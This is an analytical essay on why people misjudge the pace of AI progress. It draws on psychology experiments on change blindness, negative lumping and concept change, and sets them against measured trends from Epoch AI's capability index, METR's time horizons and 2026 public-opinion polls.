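The percentages from these experiments cannot be applied to language models, because the changes took seconds, whereas AI models improve over months. Users also have to infer a chatbot's quality from answers that vary from one question to the next, which should make a gradual improvement even harder to notice than a gradual change of colour.

Other differences make AI progress easier to notice. Developers announce their releases, and journalists and other users discuss them. A user can also save old answers, or run an old model again if the developer still offers it. And because AI improves in distinct steps, switching models is more like seeing two photographs with a blank screen between them than watching one fade continuously into the other.

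The bias in the couch experiment also differs from a rising standard. A person whose standard has risen may see accurately how good a new model is but expect more of it. The viewers who missed the change in the couch misjudged its present colour, which they saw as too similar to the original one. A user who still thinks of ChatGPT as the system she tried in 2023 would similarly underestimate progress, even if her standard hadn't risen.

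The experiments show that people can miss a large change in plain view when it happens gradually, even if they are looking for it and would easily see the same change if it happened quickly. A report of no great improvement from someone who has used every model since GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence that there was none.

### Tasks that leave no room for improvement

Sometimes a user doesn't notice a better model because the old one already did her task well, so the new one can't produce a visibly better answer. Benchmarks saturate for the same reason. The table uses a success curve to show how this ceiling affects two users of the same models. The curve follows the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with invented difficulties of 100 for an easy task and 145 for a hard one, and an assumed slope of 0.15.

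| Model | Index score | Success on the easy task | Success on the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 98.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 98.7% | 8% |
| o1 | 142.7 | 99.8% | 41% |
| o3 | 147.1 | 99.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 99.9% | 68% |

Someone who gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 twenty hard tasks each could expect about one success from GPT-4 and 13 or 14 from GPT-5. With twenty easy tasks each, there is about a two-thirds chance that neither model would fail. GPT-5 fails on one easy task in 1,800 and GPT-4 on one in 52, but a user would take a long time to notice the difference.

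Improvement is also hard to notice on very difficult tasks. On a task with a difficulty of 200, GPT-5 would succeed about once in 1,800 attempts and GPT-4 almost never, so they would seem equally useless. A user whose requests are all either very easy or nearly impossible would see hardly any progress between the two models.

A ceiling differs from adaptation because the user's judgment is correct. The new model is no better for her easy task in any way that matters, and this would still be true if she forgot her past experience or if the developer released all the gains at once. She would be wrong only if she generalized from her own requests to AI as a whole.

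The journalist Garrison Lovely argued before GPT-5 came out that AI progress had not stalled but had become "invisible to most people", in a January 2025 Time essay titled *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. The largest recent gains were in graduate-level science and programming. In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on the hardest part of a set of PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 o1 had overtaken human experts. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Few people ever ask a chatbot such questions, but they do see its mistakes. Lovely gives the example of chatbots failing to count the letters in "strawberry", which made it easy to dismiss progress elsewhere.

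He also said that many mainstream news sites ignored o3 in the weeks after OpenAI announced it. If so, people who couldn't see the gains for themselves weren't reading about them either.

Lovely's argument explains casual users' indifference better than experts' indifference. Daniel Litt, a mathematician well able to judge, noticed no real improvement in his own field with GPT-5. People also don't always need expertise to recognize a better result. Someone who can't read code can still tell whether the program she asked for runs. Lovely conceded that the hidden improvements might be a smaller leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

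### Yes-or-no outcomes

People seem to find a gradual trend more striking when they see it as a series of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a program runs. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with a lake where residents skated in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years, and the other half saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

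People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The published version of the study, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a modest difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations. The difference persisted when the researchers added a trendline to the temperature graph, so failure to spot the warming doesn't fully explain it. It also appeared with real temperature and freeze records.

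A second experiment with 398 people suggested a reason. When asked whether the data contained an abrupt change, 73% of those who saw the lake data said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who perceived an abrupt change also rated the impact higher. Neither graph contained one, because the underlying rate of change was constant.

Liu and colleagues then showed that an ideal statistical observer would tend to make the same mistake. They calculated the probability that the data changed abruptly after year $i$:

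$$P(\delta = i \mid X) \propto P(X \mid \delta = i)\,P(\delta = i)$$

Here $X$ is the whole series and $\delta$ is the position of the change. A gradual shift in temperature is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between warm and cold years, so the probability is spread over many years. For the lake, the model can adjust only the frequency of freezing, and the probability tends to concentrate on a few years.

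The hard task in the success curve shows how this might work for AI. The best model's success rate climbs in small steps for much of the period, but a user who asks only whether AI can do the task more often than not would answer "no" for every model up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and "yes" for o3. She would remember o3 as a breakthrough, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 2.4 index points behind. Obsolete describes a real example. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, but its successors InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 could. Lovely credits this ability with making ChatGPT's success possible. Most of the public discovered it all at once in late 2022.

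Gradual progress can therefore feel too slow or too sudden, depending on what people pay attention to. The climate study is only indirect evidence for this, because its participants saw 80 years of data on one graph, while AI users experience each release separately and have to remember the earlier ones.

### Thaler's case for separate gains

The strongest theoretical objection is that small gains should please people more than large ones, not less. The economist Richard Thaler set out the reasoning in a theory of how people mentally group gains and losses. Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, started from the value function of prospect theory, which describes how people respond to changes rather than to absolute levels. Each additional unit of gain adds less satisfaction than the one before, so for two gains $x$ and $y$,

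$$v(x) + v(y) > v(x + y)$$

AcaWiki's summary of *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* lists four principles that follow from the shape of the function, the first being to "segregate gains". Consistent with this, people in the lottery study mentioned earlier expected to enjoy two prizes more if they won them at different times.

The Elo example has the same property. Each 40-point step gives the new model a win rate 5.7 percentage points above 50% against its predecessor, so ten steps add up to 57 percentage points, whereas a single 400-point step gives only 41. A user who noticed and added up every small advantage would be more impressed by the gradual series.

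Whether Thaler's prediction holds for AI therefore depends on whether people notice the individual gains. The ten steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5 illustrate roughly how large those gains would have to be. Suppose a user compares each new leader with the one before, and her satisfaction with each gain is the square root of its size in index points. If she notices all ten steps, her total satisfaction is 14.0, almost three times the 4.9 she would get from a single release with the whole improvement. If she notices only steps of at least 5 points, only o1-mini and o1 count, and her total is 5.0, about the same as for the single release. If her threshold is above about 6 points, the single release satisfies her more, and above 6.6 she notices none of the ten steps.

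Thaler's prediction should hold best when people know the size of each improvement without having to detect it. A lottery winner knows exactly how much she has won, even if it is only $25. Similarly, an AI user can read on a price list that a model costs 10% less or accepts longer documents, and several such announcements might well please her more than a single larger one. But she has to judge the quality of a model's answers from experience. A programmer who runs every new model on the same saved problems will detect smaller improvements than someone who relies on a general impression, so frequent releases should please the programmer more.

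By another of Thaler's principles, large releases are more satisfying even when people do notice small changes. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, so people are happier when a loss is cancelled against a larger gain than when they experience the two separately. Frequent revisions expose users to every setback. For example, three revisions might raise a model's quality by 3 points, lower it by 1.5 and raise it by 3 again. If losses count double and satisfaction is otherwise proportional to the change, someone who uses every version gets 3 − 3 + 3 = 3 units of satisfaction, while someone who goes straight to the final version gets 4.5. The 1.5-point drop is about the size of the apparent dip in the second version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

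## Why partial progress towards a promised threshold is dismissed

People can notice an improvement and still treat it as worthless because it fell short of a target. O'Brien (2022), in *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress*, called this negative lumping. When two efforts both miss the target, observers tend to say they are the same, even if one came much closer. O'Brien ran fourteen experiments on this with 10,556 adults.

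### Two efforts that both fall short

In the first experiment, 401 people read about eight pairs that had set out to improve, each with a different kind of problem. In one pair, for example, two manufacturers were trying to reduce their environmental harm, and in another, two students were trying to break bad habits. Both members of a pair started from the same point. After a year, an outside evaluator gave one of them between 1 and 20 improvement points and the other between 21 and 40. For each pair, participants said which member they considered superior, or that they saw no difference.

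With no further information, 85% picked the one that had improved more. O'Brien told other participants that the evaluator also had a cut-off, somewhere between 41 and 60 points, and that any score below it was a fail. Only 55% of them picked the better one, although the scores came from the same ranges. (These figures include a few people who picked the wrong one, which happened in about 6% of choices across the experiments.)

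Perhaps any dividing line makes the things on one side of it look alike. To test this, he gave other people pairs that had scored between 61 and 100. Of those who saw no cut-off, 82% picked the better of the pair, compared with 76% of those who knew both had passed. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Later experiments varied the design. In one, everyone saw scores from the same ranges and only the cut-off differed. In another, an evaluator had asked two organizations for three reforms. One organization made one of them and the other made two, and some participants learned that neither had made the most important reform. In a third, participants could stake $1 of their $2 payment on which of two groups would do better in a test of motor skills, knowing which group had improved more in training.

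| What participants did | No pass mark | Both passed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the higher of two scores | 78% | 75% | 60% |
| Picked the organization with more reforms | 85% | 84% | 69% |
| Took the bet | 76% | 73% | 57% |

The bet is the most informative of these results, because the pass mark did not affect which group would win. People who declined because both groups had failed were giving up a likely gain. O'Brien had invented the two groups and paid everyone $3 in the end, but participants didn't know that when they chose.

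Averaged over the experiments, a failure label led about 23% of people to dismiss a difference they would otherwise have recognized, compared with 5% for a success label. But in all the results above, more than half of the people who saw two failures told them apart.

### Why failures look alike

O'Brien attributes the effect to what people infer about effort. A pass mark leads people to ask whether someone did what he was supposed to do, rather than how much he has improved. If he didn't, they assume he wasn't serious about changing and are reluctant to credit gains that seem to have taken little effort.

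He tested this with 304 people who compared two organizations trying to reform a culture of harassment. They rated the difference between the two from 1 (basically the same) to 7 (the more improved one clearly ahead). When he gave no pass mark, the average was 5.0 both for how favourably they saw the organizations and for how hard the organizations had tried. When both had missed the pass mark, the averages were 3.5 and 3.6. The two ratings fell together, which fits the explanation but doesn't show that one caused the other.

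He therefore varied the signs of effort directly. People no longer detectably lumped failures together when the organizations hadn't known about the cut-off, or when the evaluator had scored them only one month into a one-year programme. Lumping was also much weaker when he described the cut-off as exceptionally high.

In another experiment, two companies had each increased the diversity of their workforce by 20%, and 99% of people said there was no difference between them. But when people learned that a lottery had given one company a target of 10%, which it beat, and the other a target of 30%, which it missed, only 55% said there was no difference.

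O'Brien assumes that most people who lump failures together can see the difference between them but decline to give credit for it. If he is right, negative lumping is not a form of change blindness, and someone who dismisses a new AI model as more of the same may know that it makes fewer mistakes.

O'Brien's last experiment, on rewards, is harder to interpret. Participants divided an imaginary fund among countries according to a real ranking of 57 countries' climate policies. Each participant saw two countries near the top and two near the bottom, and the countries in each pair were about 3 places and 5 points apart. On average, participants gave the better country in the top pair an extra 6.3% of the fund, but the better country in the bottom pair only an extra 2.9%. O'Brien had predicted that hiding the ranking's category labels, such as "very low", would reduce this contrast, but it made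 no significant difference. He suggests that the two ends of a long list look like separate categories even without labels, and a follow-up survey supported him. A simpler explanation is that people may have given the worst performers less money, which would also shrink the difference between any two of them.

### Version numbers and AGI as pass marks

People can treat a name such as GPT-5 as a threshold even though nobody has written down what a model must do to deserve it. They expected GPT-5 to bring new abilities, as earlier numbered releases had, and a model either passes or fails that kind of test.

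Suppose someone expected GPT-5 to lengthen the time horizon by as large a factor as GPT-4 had, which was 36 in METR's older results. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and o3's was about 17 times as long. Without that expectation, she would probably say that GPT-5 was better than o3. But both models fell short of it, and O'Brien's results suggest that this would make her more likely to call them the same. She could then easily conclude that AI has stopped improving.

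AGI is a higher threshold and is even less clearly defined. Someone who asked only whether each new model was AGI could have answered "no" for GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5. They might then conclude that nothing had changed between releases, although the models had improved a great deal.

The version number should cause more lumping than AGI. O'Brien found less lumping when the threshold was very high or when plenty of time remained, and AGI is a very high threshold with no agreed deadline. The launch of GPT-5 was more like the end of the year in his experiments, because the model was finished and OpenAI knew what people expected of it.

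The lottery experiment suggests that people might have liked the same model more under a more modest name. If OpenAI had called it o4, a gain of 2.9 index points over o3 in less than four months might have seemed respectable. But the more impressive name may also have helped, as flattering descriptions did in Morabito and colleagues' experiment.

A model that passes the threshold should get more credit for its progress, for two reasons. First, people still distinguish between successes, so a programmer who only wants AI to fix her code more often than not might be satisfied with o3 and still appreciate that GPT-5 fixes more. Second, crossing the threshold may make the improvement look larger than it is. According to *Perceiving Attitude Change*, which draws on experiments with 2,880 participants, people think an attitude has changed more when it goes from negative to positive than when it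 moves just as far without changing sides. By analogy, a model that goes from useless to useful should seem to have improved more than one that goes from bad to less bad by the same amount.

### More evidence for improvement than for decline

People also need more evidence to conclude that something has improved than that it has got worse. O'Brien and Nadav Klein showed this in ten studies published in 2017, which Jacobs describes in *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out*.

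In the first study, 239 people read eight scenarios about gradual change and said how many signs would convince them that the change was lasting. For example, some said how many poor performances, from one to ten, would put a good athlete in "official decline", while others said how many good performances would mean that a poor athlete was "officially improving". Whatever the subject, people needed fewer signs to be convinced of decline than of improvement.

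In another study, O'Brien and Klein showed 500 people the same ambiguous graph, supposedly of the American economy from the 1950s to the 2000s. They told half of them that it showed gradual improvement and the other half that it showed gradual decline. The decline group was more confident that the graph showed a real trend and not noise.

The question about athletes compares a good player with a poor one, so part of the difference could come from the starting point. Five separate experiments on moral character by the same researchers are less open to this objection. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why It's So Hard to Shake a Bad First Impression*, 201 people read about an office worker called Barbara, whose behaviour towards her colleagues was mostly neutral. In these experiments too, people needed less evidence to notice a moral decline than a moral improvement.

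If AI users apply the same double standard, they will sometimes report a decline in a model that hasn't changed. Imagine a user whose days with a chatbot are good or bad purely by chance, with equal probability. The average wait for a run of $n$ bad days, or of $n$ good ones, is

$$E_n = 2^{n+1} - 2$$

days. If three bad days in a row convince her that the chatbot has got worse, she will reach that conclusion after two weeks on average. If it takes six good days in a row to convince her that it has improved, she will wait 126 days. The runs of three and six are invented, but any gap between the two standards makes false reports of decline more common than false reports of improvement.

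O'Brien (2024) later proposed that the amount of evidence people need to recognize a change depends partly on whether the change would be worth responding to. If so, a programmer who could save hours by switching to a new model should recognize an improvement sooner than someone who would keep working the same way.

### Failures that become rarer

A model can also fail less often without people noticing, because they may count more things as failures. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this kind of shift in seven studies, each with 21 to 91 Harvard students.

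In the first study, students saw 1,000 dots one at a time and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some students, the share of blue dots then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students called some in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing 50% blue dots hardly changed their judgments.

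Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the effect, and neither did asking them to be consistent. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent students reduced but did not eliminate it. Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening and when 84 students reviewed proposals for scientific experiments. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

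Users could miss an improvement in AI if they count more kinds of faults as failures when errors become rare. Suppose that, in every 100 answers, an old chatbot gives 10 with factual errors and 15 that are accurate but badly organized, and a new one gives 3 and 9. A user who counts only factual errors would see failures fall from 10 to 3. But if she starts counting bad organization too because errors have become rare, her total rises from 10 to 12, although both faults are less common than before. The "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

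Whether people widen the definition depends on whether they get feedback on their answers. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed answers from 51 people. When participants were told after each answer whether they were right, they became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue as blue dots grew rarer. Without this feedback, they became more willing, as in the original study. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback see that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious.

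A programmer who runs a fixed set of tests on a model's code gets something like this feedback, because the tests define what counts as a failure. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice gets no such feedback, so her idea of a bad answer can shift more easily.

The effect may not be universal either. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites research that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. This suggests the effect depends on what people have learned about a subject as well as how often they see it.

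### Solved tasks and the meaning of intelligence

AI researchers have complained for decades that once a computer can do something, people stop seeing it as a sign of intelligence. They call this the AI effect, and chess is the standard example. Many people once thought that only a truly intelligent machine could beat the world champion, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, sceptics dismissed the win as mere calculation.

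The closest parallel is a less quoted study by Levari and colleagues, in which students became less likely to call an in-between dot blue as blue dots became more common, rising from 6% to 50%. Similarly, as computers do more things that once seemed impressive, people may call fewer of those things "intelligent".

The AI effect differs from negative lumping, because the pass marks in O'Brien's experiments stayed fixed. But the two could combine. If people raise the mark whenever a model reaches it, and see little difference between models below the mark, AI will always seem to be failing.

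A fair reply to the complaint is that people may revise a standard because the old test turned out to be a poor one. Chess seemed a good test of general intelligence only as long as people assumed that winning required it. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do little besides play chess. Its victory showed that the assumption was wrong, so people who dropped chess as a test had learned something from the result.

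Daniel Gilbert, one of Levari's co-authors, thinks that definitions should sometimes change. In Harvard Gazette's *We solved the problem! Now let's unsolve it*, he says an emergency-room doctor should make a patient with a broken arm wait while there are gunshot victims to treat, but not on a quiet Sunday. But a radiologist should not start calling more things tumours because tumours have become rare.

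A user choosing a model is, much like the doctor, right to judge each one against the best available today, even if any of them would have delighted her in 2023. Anyone measuring the pace of progress is in the radiologist's position and needs a standard that stays the same. They can still switch to a better test, provided that they also run it on the old models. If GPT-4 scored 5% on the new test and GPT-5 scored 50%, both might fail, but AI would clearly have improved.

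### How far the experiments apply to AI

O'Brien studied people and organizations with something to put right, such as polluters, corrupt local governments, struggling athletes and patients with antisocial behaviour. A language model has done nothing wrong and has no duty to reform, so his results may apply better to opinions of OpenAI, which had made promises, than to opinions of GPT-5. There seems to be no published experiment on negative lumping in judgments of AI models. A simple experiment could show all participants the same answers from two successive models, tell half of them that neither model had reached the level its developer promised, and test whether that half more often says there is no difference between the models.

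His explanation also gives a reason to expect a weaker effect, since few people can doubt that companies spending billions of dollars on AI are seriously trying to improve it. The exceptions might be users who suspected GPT-5's router of saving OpenAI money at their expense.

The comparison is different too. His participants saw exact scores for two organizations that had started level, whereas AI users compare a model with its predecessor, usually from memory and without scores. If they are unsure how much better the new model is, they might be more likely to call the two the same, or they might not clearly see that the new one missed the promised threshold.

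O'Brien acknowledges that a pass mark is sometimes real, and that lumping together everything below it is then reasonable. A company that wants AI to process invoices without supervision might need 99% accuracy, so a model that gets 80% right and one that gets 95% right are equally unusable. But the second model makes a quarter as many mistakes, which is a large improvement even though the company still has to process its invoices by hand.

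## Comparing how fast progress feels with how fast it is measured

The claim that AI has slowed down can be checked only against a measured rate of progress. The ECI and METR's time horizon both indicate that progress sped up during 2024, but they give different estimates of how much. The time horizon also provides little information about progress in 2026, because the best models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure well.

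### How fast the index and the time horizon have risen

Epoch AI dates the speed-up on its index to April 2024. The estimate rests on the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, to which it fitted a line that bends once:

$$C(t) = c + b_1 t + (b_2 - b_1)\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

Here $C(t)$ is the best score at time $t$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the yearly gains before and after the bend, and $\tau$ is the date of the bend. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 fitted best, with gains of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it.

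With only seventeen data points, both rates are fairly uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on resampled data, the 90% intervals ran from 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and from 13 to 18 for the later one. The later rate could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. A bent line fits better than a straight one, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence. Epoch AI did not test the bent line against smooth exponential growth, in which the yearly gain would have risen throughout, with no sudden change.

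The interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, even though Epoch AI links the speed-up to those models. This mismatch may come from fitting a continuous line. In the data behind the fit, o1-mini and o1 raised the record by about 10 points in one autumn. A continuous line can't jump, so it has to start climbing early to reach the later scores. If so, the apparent faster trend from April was partly a sudden step that autumn. Epoch AI's reported rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 starts from o1-mini, so it avoids part of this problem.

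METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected the values for recent models downward, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short. Using the older task suite, Epoch AI found that the time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. It estimated a speed-up of about 90% for the index.

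METR's time horizon, a measure people often use to avoid benchmark saturation, is now saturating too. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a model's time horizon requires a good number of tasks long enough for the model to fail, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite would take a skilled person eight hours or more. This shortage makes estimates for more capable models less precise. In the older results, the top of the margin of error is 4 times the bottom for GPT-5 and 11 times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). For Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours.

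### How the choice of scale creates slowdowns and speed-ups

The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon doubles every few months, yet the two can describe the same progress. Rearranging the formula behind the index gives the odds of success on a benchmark:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = e^{a(C-D)}$$

Each extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the odds grow exponentially when points rise steadily. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubled for every 5.2 points gained on the index. At that ratio, a gain of 8.3 points a year means the time horizon doubles every seven and a half months, and a gain of 15.5 points a year means it doubles every four months. "The same gain every year" and "doubling every four months" can describe the same trend, but they would give a newspaper reader very different impressions. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before testing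 it for acceleration, because any steady doubling would look like acceleration on a scale of minutes.

Percentages distort the picture in another way. If capability rises by $g$ points a year, a benchmark score changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = a\,g\,s\,(1-s)$$

With $g = 15$ and the slope of 0.15 assumed earlier, the score climbs by 56 percentage points a year when the model gets half the answers right, by 20 when it gets 90% right and by 4 when it gets 98% right. On a single test, progress will therefore seem to speed up and then slow down, even if the models improve at a constant rate.

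Scores that Epoch AI has collected show how much the choice of test matters. GPT-4o came out seven months before o1, and GPT-5 nearly eight months after it, so the two gains in each row cover similar periods. (The GPT-4o scores come from its August and November 2024 versions. Where a model has two scores, the table gives the higher.)

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-5 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
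| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49% | 77% | 85% | 28 | 8 |
| SimpleBench, common sense | 18% | 40% | 57% | 22 | 17 |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 0% | 9% | 25% | 9 | 16 |
| VPCT, physics from pictures | 40% | 37% | 66% | −3 | 29 |

Progress slowed sharply on the first test, slowed a little on the second and sped up on the other two. Measuring gains as ratios instead of percentage points also changes the comparison. On GPQA Diamond, the second gain is less than a third of the first in percentage points, but the share of wrong answers fell by 55% and then 35%, a much milder slowdown. On FrontierMath, the ratio for the first gain is infinite.

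Once models score near the maximum on a test, researchers replace it with a harder one on which the models do badly. Someone who follows only the old test will think progress has stopped, while someone who follows only the newest will see one breakthrough after another. Scores on the same test can also differ widely depending on how evaluators run it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, when the set-up discarded its reasoning after every move. It scored 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Comparing models across the two set-ups could suggest a large gain or decline that is only due to the set-up.

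Re-estimating an index can do the same. In the edition of the ECI with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored o3-pro at 148.75, 1.25 points below GPT-5. In the September 2026 edition, the gap is 2.49 points. The models came out 58 days apart, so the implied rate of progress is about 8 points a year in the first edition and 16 in the second. On this comparison alone, a person could have concluded in January that the pace of progress had halved and in September that it had not slowed.

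Different measures can disagree for years. OpenAI recently published a measure of pre-training alone, the log-perplexity of its base models:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token in a text it had not seen, and a lower $L$ is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that $L$ differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved hugely up to GPT-6.2. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by about 26 points. The small change in $L$ over that period supports Cal Newport's claim that pre-training had stopped producing gains, but not his conclusion that models had stopped improving, because $L$ does not measure gains from post-training.

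The flat stretch may also be partly an artifact. $L$ is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens starting with GPT-4o. If the new tokens contained 10% more text on average, an equally good model would have an $L$ about 10% higher, which could hide a real gain. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

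### Polls on the pace of AI

Pollsters ask Americans about the pace of AI every few weeks, usually whether it is too fast, too slow or about right. Around six in ten voters chose "too fast" in a January poll reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), and similar majorities did so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov polls found 71% in mid-May (YouGov, 2026) and 65% about three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported the most recent poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

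| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 63% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, mid-May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, late May | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, October | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The fall from 71% to 65% in three weeks probably doesn't reflect a change in opinion. The answers in the first YouGov poll add up to 100%, but 12% of people in the second had no opinion, and excluding them turns the fall into a small rise. The Fox News poll asked about the use of AI rather than its development. The differences between the polls are therefore poor evidence of a trend.

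A more basic problem is that "too fast" expresses discomfort. A person can think AI is improving slowly and still too fast for schools or regulators. In an August 2023 poll described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. GPT-4 was then midway through its year at the top of the index, and the best score was rising at about half its later rate. If the answers tracked the measured pace, the share wanting a slowdown should have been much lower then than in 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports a preference for slowing down over stopping, which is again about what people want to happen.

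A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came closer to asking how fast progress feels. It asked 1,397 adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. Fifty-one percent said it was, 38% said it was developing about as fast as expected, and 8% said it was developing more slowly.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that public expectations have caught up with the trend, because people who had learned it over three years of rapid progress should mostly have said "about as fast". But the answers may partly reflect discomfort. Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% against 45%), as were Democrats compared with Republicans (58% against 51%), and both women and Democrats were also more likely to be very concerned about AI. Worry may make the pace seem faster, or some people may have used the question to say that they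 were worried.

Half of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI affected their daily lives some or a lot, about the same as in April 2025, although the share using it to research topics had risen from 37% to 51%. In the Fox News poll, 53% of voters said AI had made little difference to their lives. A large part of the public thus thinks that AI is moving very fast but has little effect on their own lives.

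Americans seem to notice that AI is getting better. According to Gallup, the share who say it performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now consider AI about as good as people. They are judging AI against a fixed standard, human performance, which may be why these ratings improve while other opinions of AI get worse.

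### Who feels that progress has stalled

If only 8% of Americans find AI progress slower than they expected, few shared the sense of stagnation that commentators described after GPT-5, at least by March 2026. It is harder to say whether that feeling was common among people who follow every release. Quinnipiac University asked people how much they knew about AI but did not report how their views on its pace varied with that knowledge, so the only test is to compare groups that know more about AI with groups that know less.

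| Group | Know a great deal or a good amount about AI | AI slower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 45% | 8% |
| Born 1997–2008 | 64% | 7% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 61% | 8% |
| Four-year college degree | 55% | 5% |
| No four-year degree | 39% | 9% |

Better-informed groups are no more likely to say that AI progress is slow, and graduates are slightly less likely to. But people can say they know a good amount about AI without having tried o1, o3 and GPT-5 within weeks of their release. A sample of 1,397 adults would contain few people who had, and their answers would barely affect the averages.

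The evidence that close followers felt stagnation therefore consists mostly of what they wrote, and people who write about AI are not a random sample even of close followers. Their writing also shows that they can be dissatisfied without believing that progress has stagnated. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, which he and many others considered extremely intelligent. People complained that it solved very hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. His readers didn't underestimate its measured ability, but they cared less about further gains in it. A poll about pace would miss that change, and a capability index isn't designed to measure it.

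### The sudden change of late 2025

A few months after the disappointment with GPT-5, many programmers reported that coding agents, which let a model edit files and run programs for long stretches without supervision, had abruptly become useful. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that such agents basically hadn't worked before December but had since. Simon Willison also regarded the models of November 2025 as an inflection point.

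The index continued to rise at its existing rate. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November, scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's data, 4 points more than GPT-5 had scored 103 days earlier. This is equivalent to 14 points a year, the same as the existing trend. Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers credited with the change, scored 149.9, just below GPT-5.

A shifting baseline can't easily explain this. The programmers' standards should have been rising at about the same rate as before, so steady progress should have kept feeling steady. Either the models reached a point where small gains made a large practical difference, or they improved faster in ways the index doesn't measure.

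Willison favoured the first explanation. He described the models as getting incrementally better until they crossed an invisible line, beyond which many harder coding problems became possible. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a programmer can do a job herself in 60 minutes. Giving it to an agent costs her 15 minutes of instructions and checking, and when the agent fails, she spends 20 minutes clearing up and then does the job herself. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the job takes her on average

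$$T(p) = 15 + 80\,(1-p)$$

minutes. With $p = 35\%$ the agent wastes 7 minutes of her time on each job, and with $p = 55\%$ it saves her 9. On the success curve used earlier, moving from 35% to 55% takes about five and a half index points, or less than five months of ordinary progress. Her behaviour would change much more abruptly than the agent did, because she would go from never using it for such jobs to using it for all of them.

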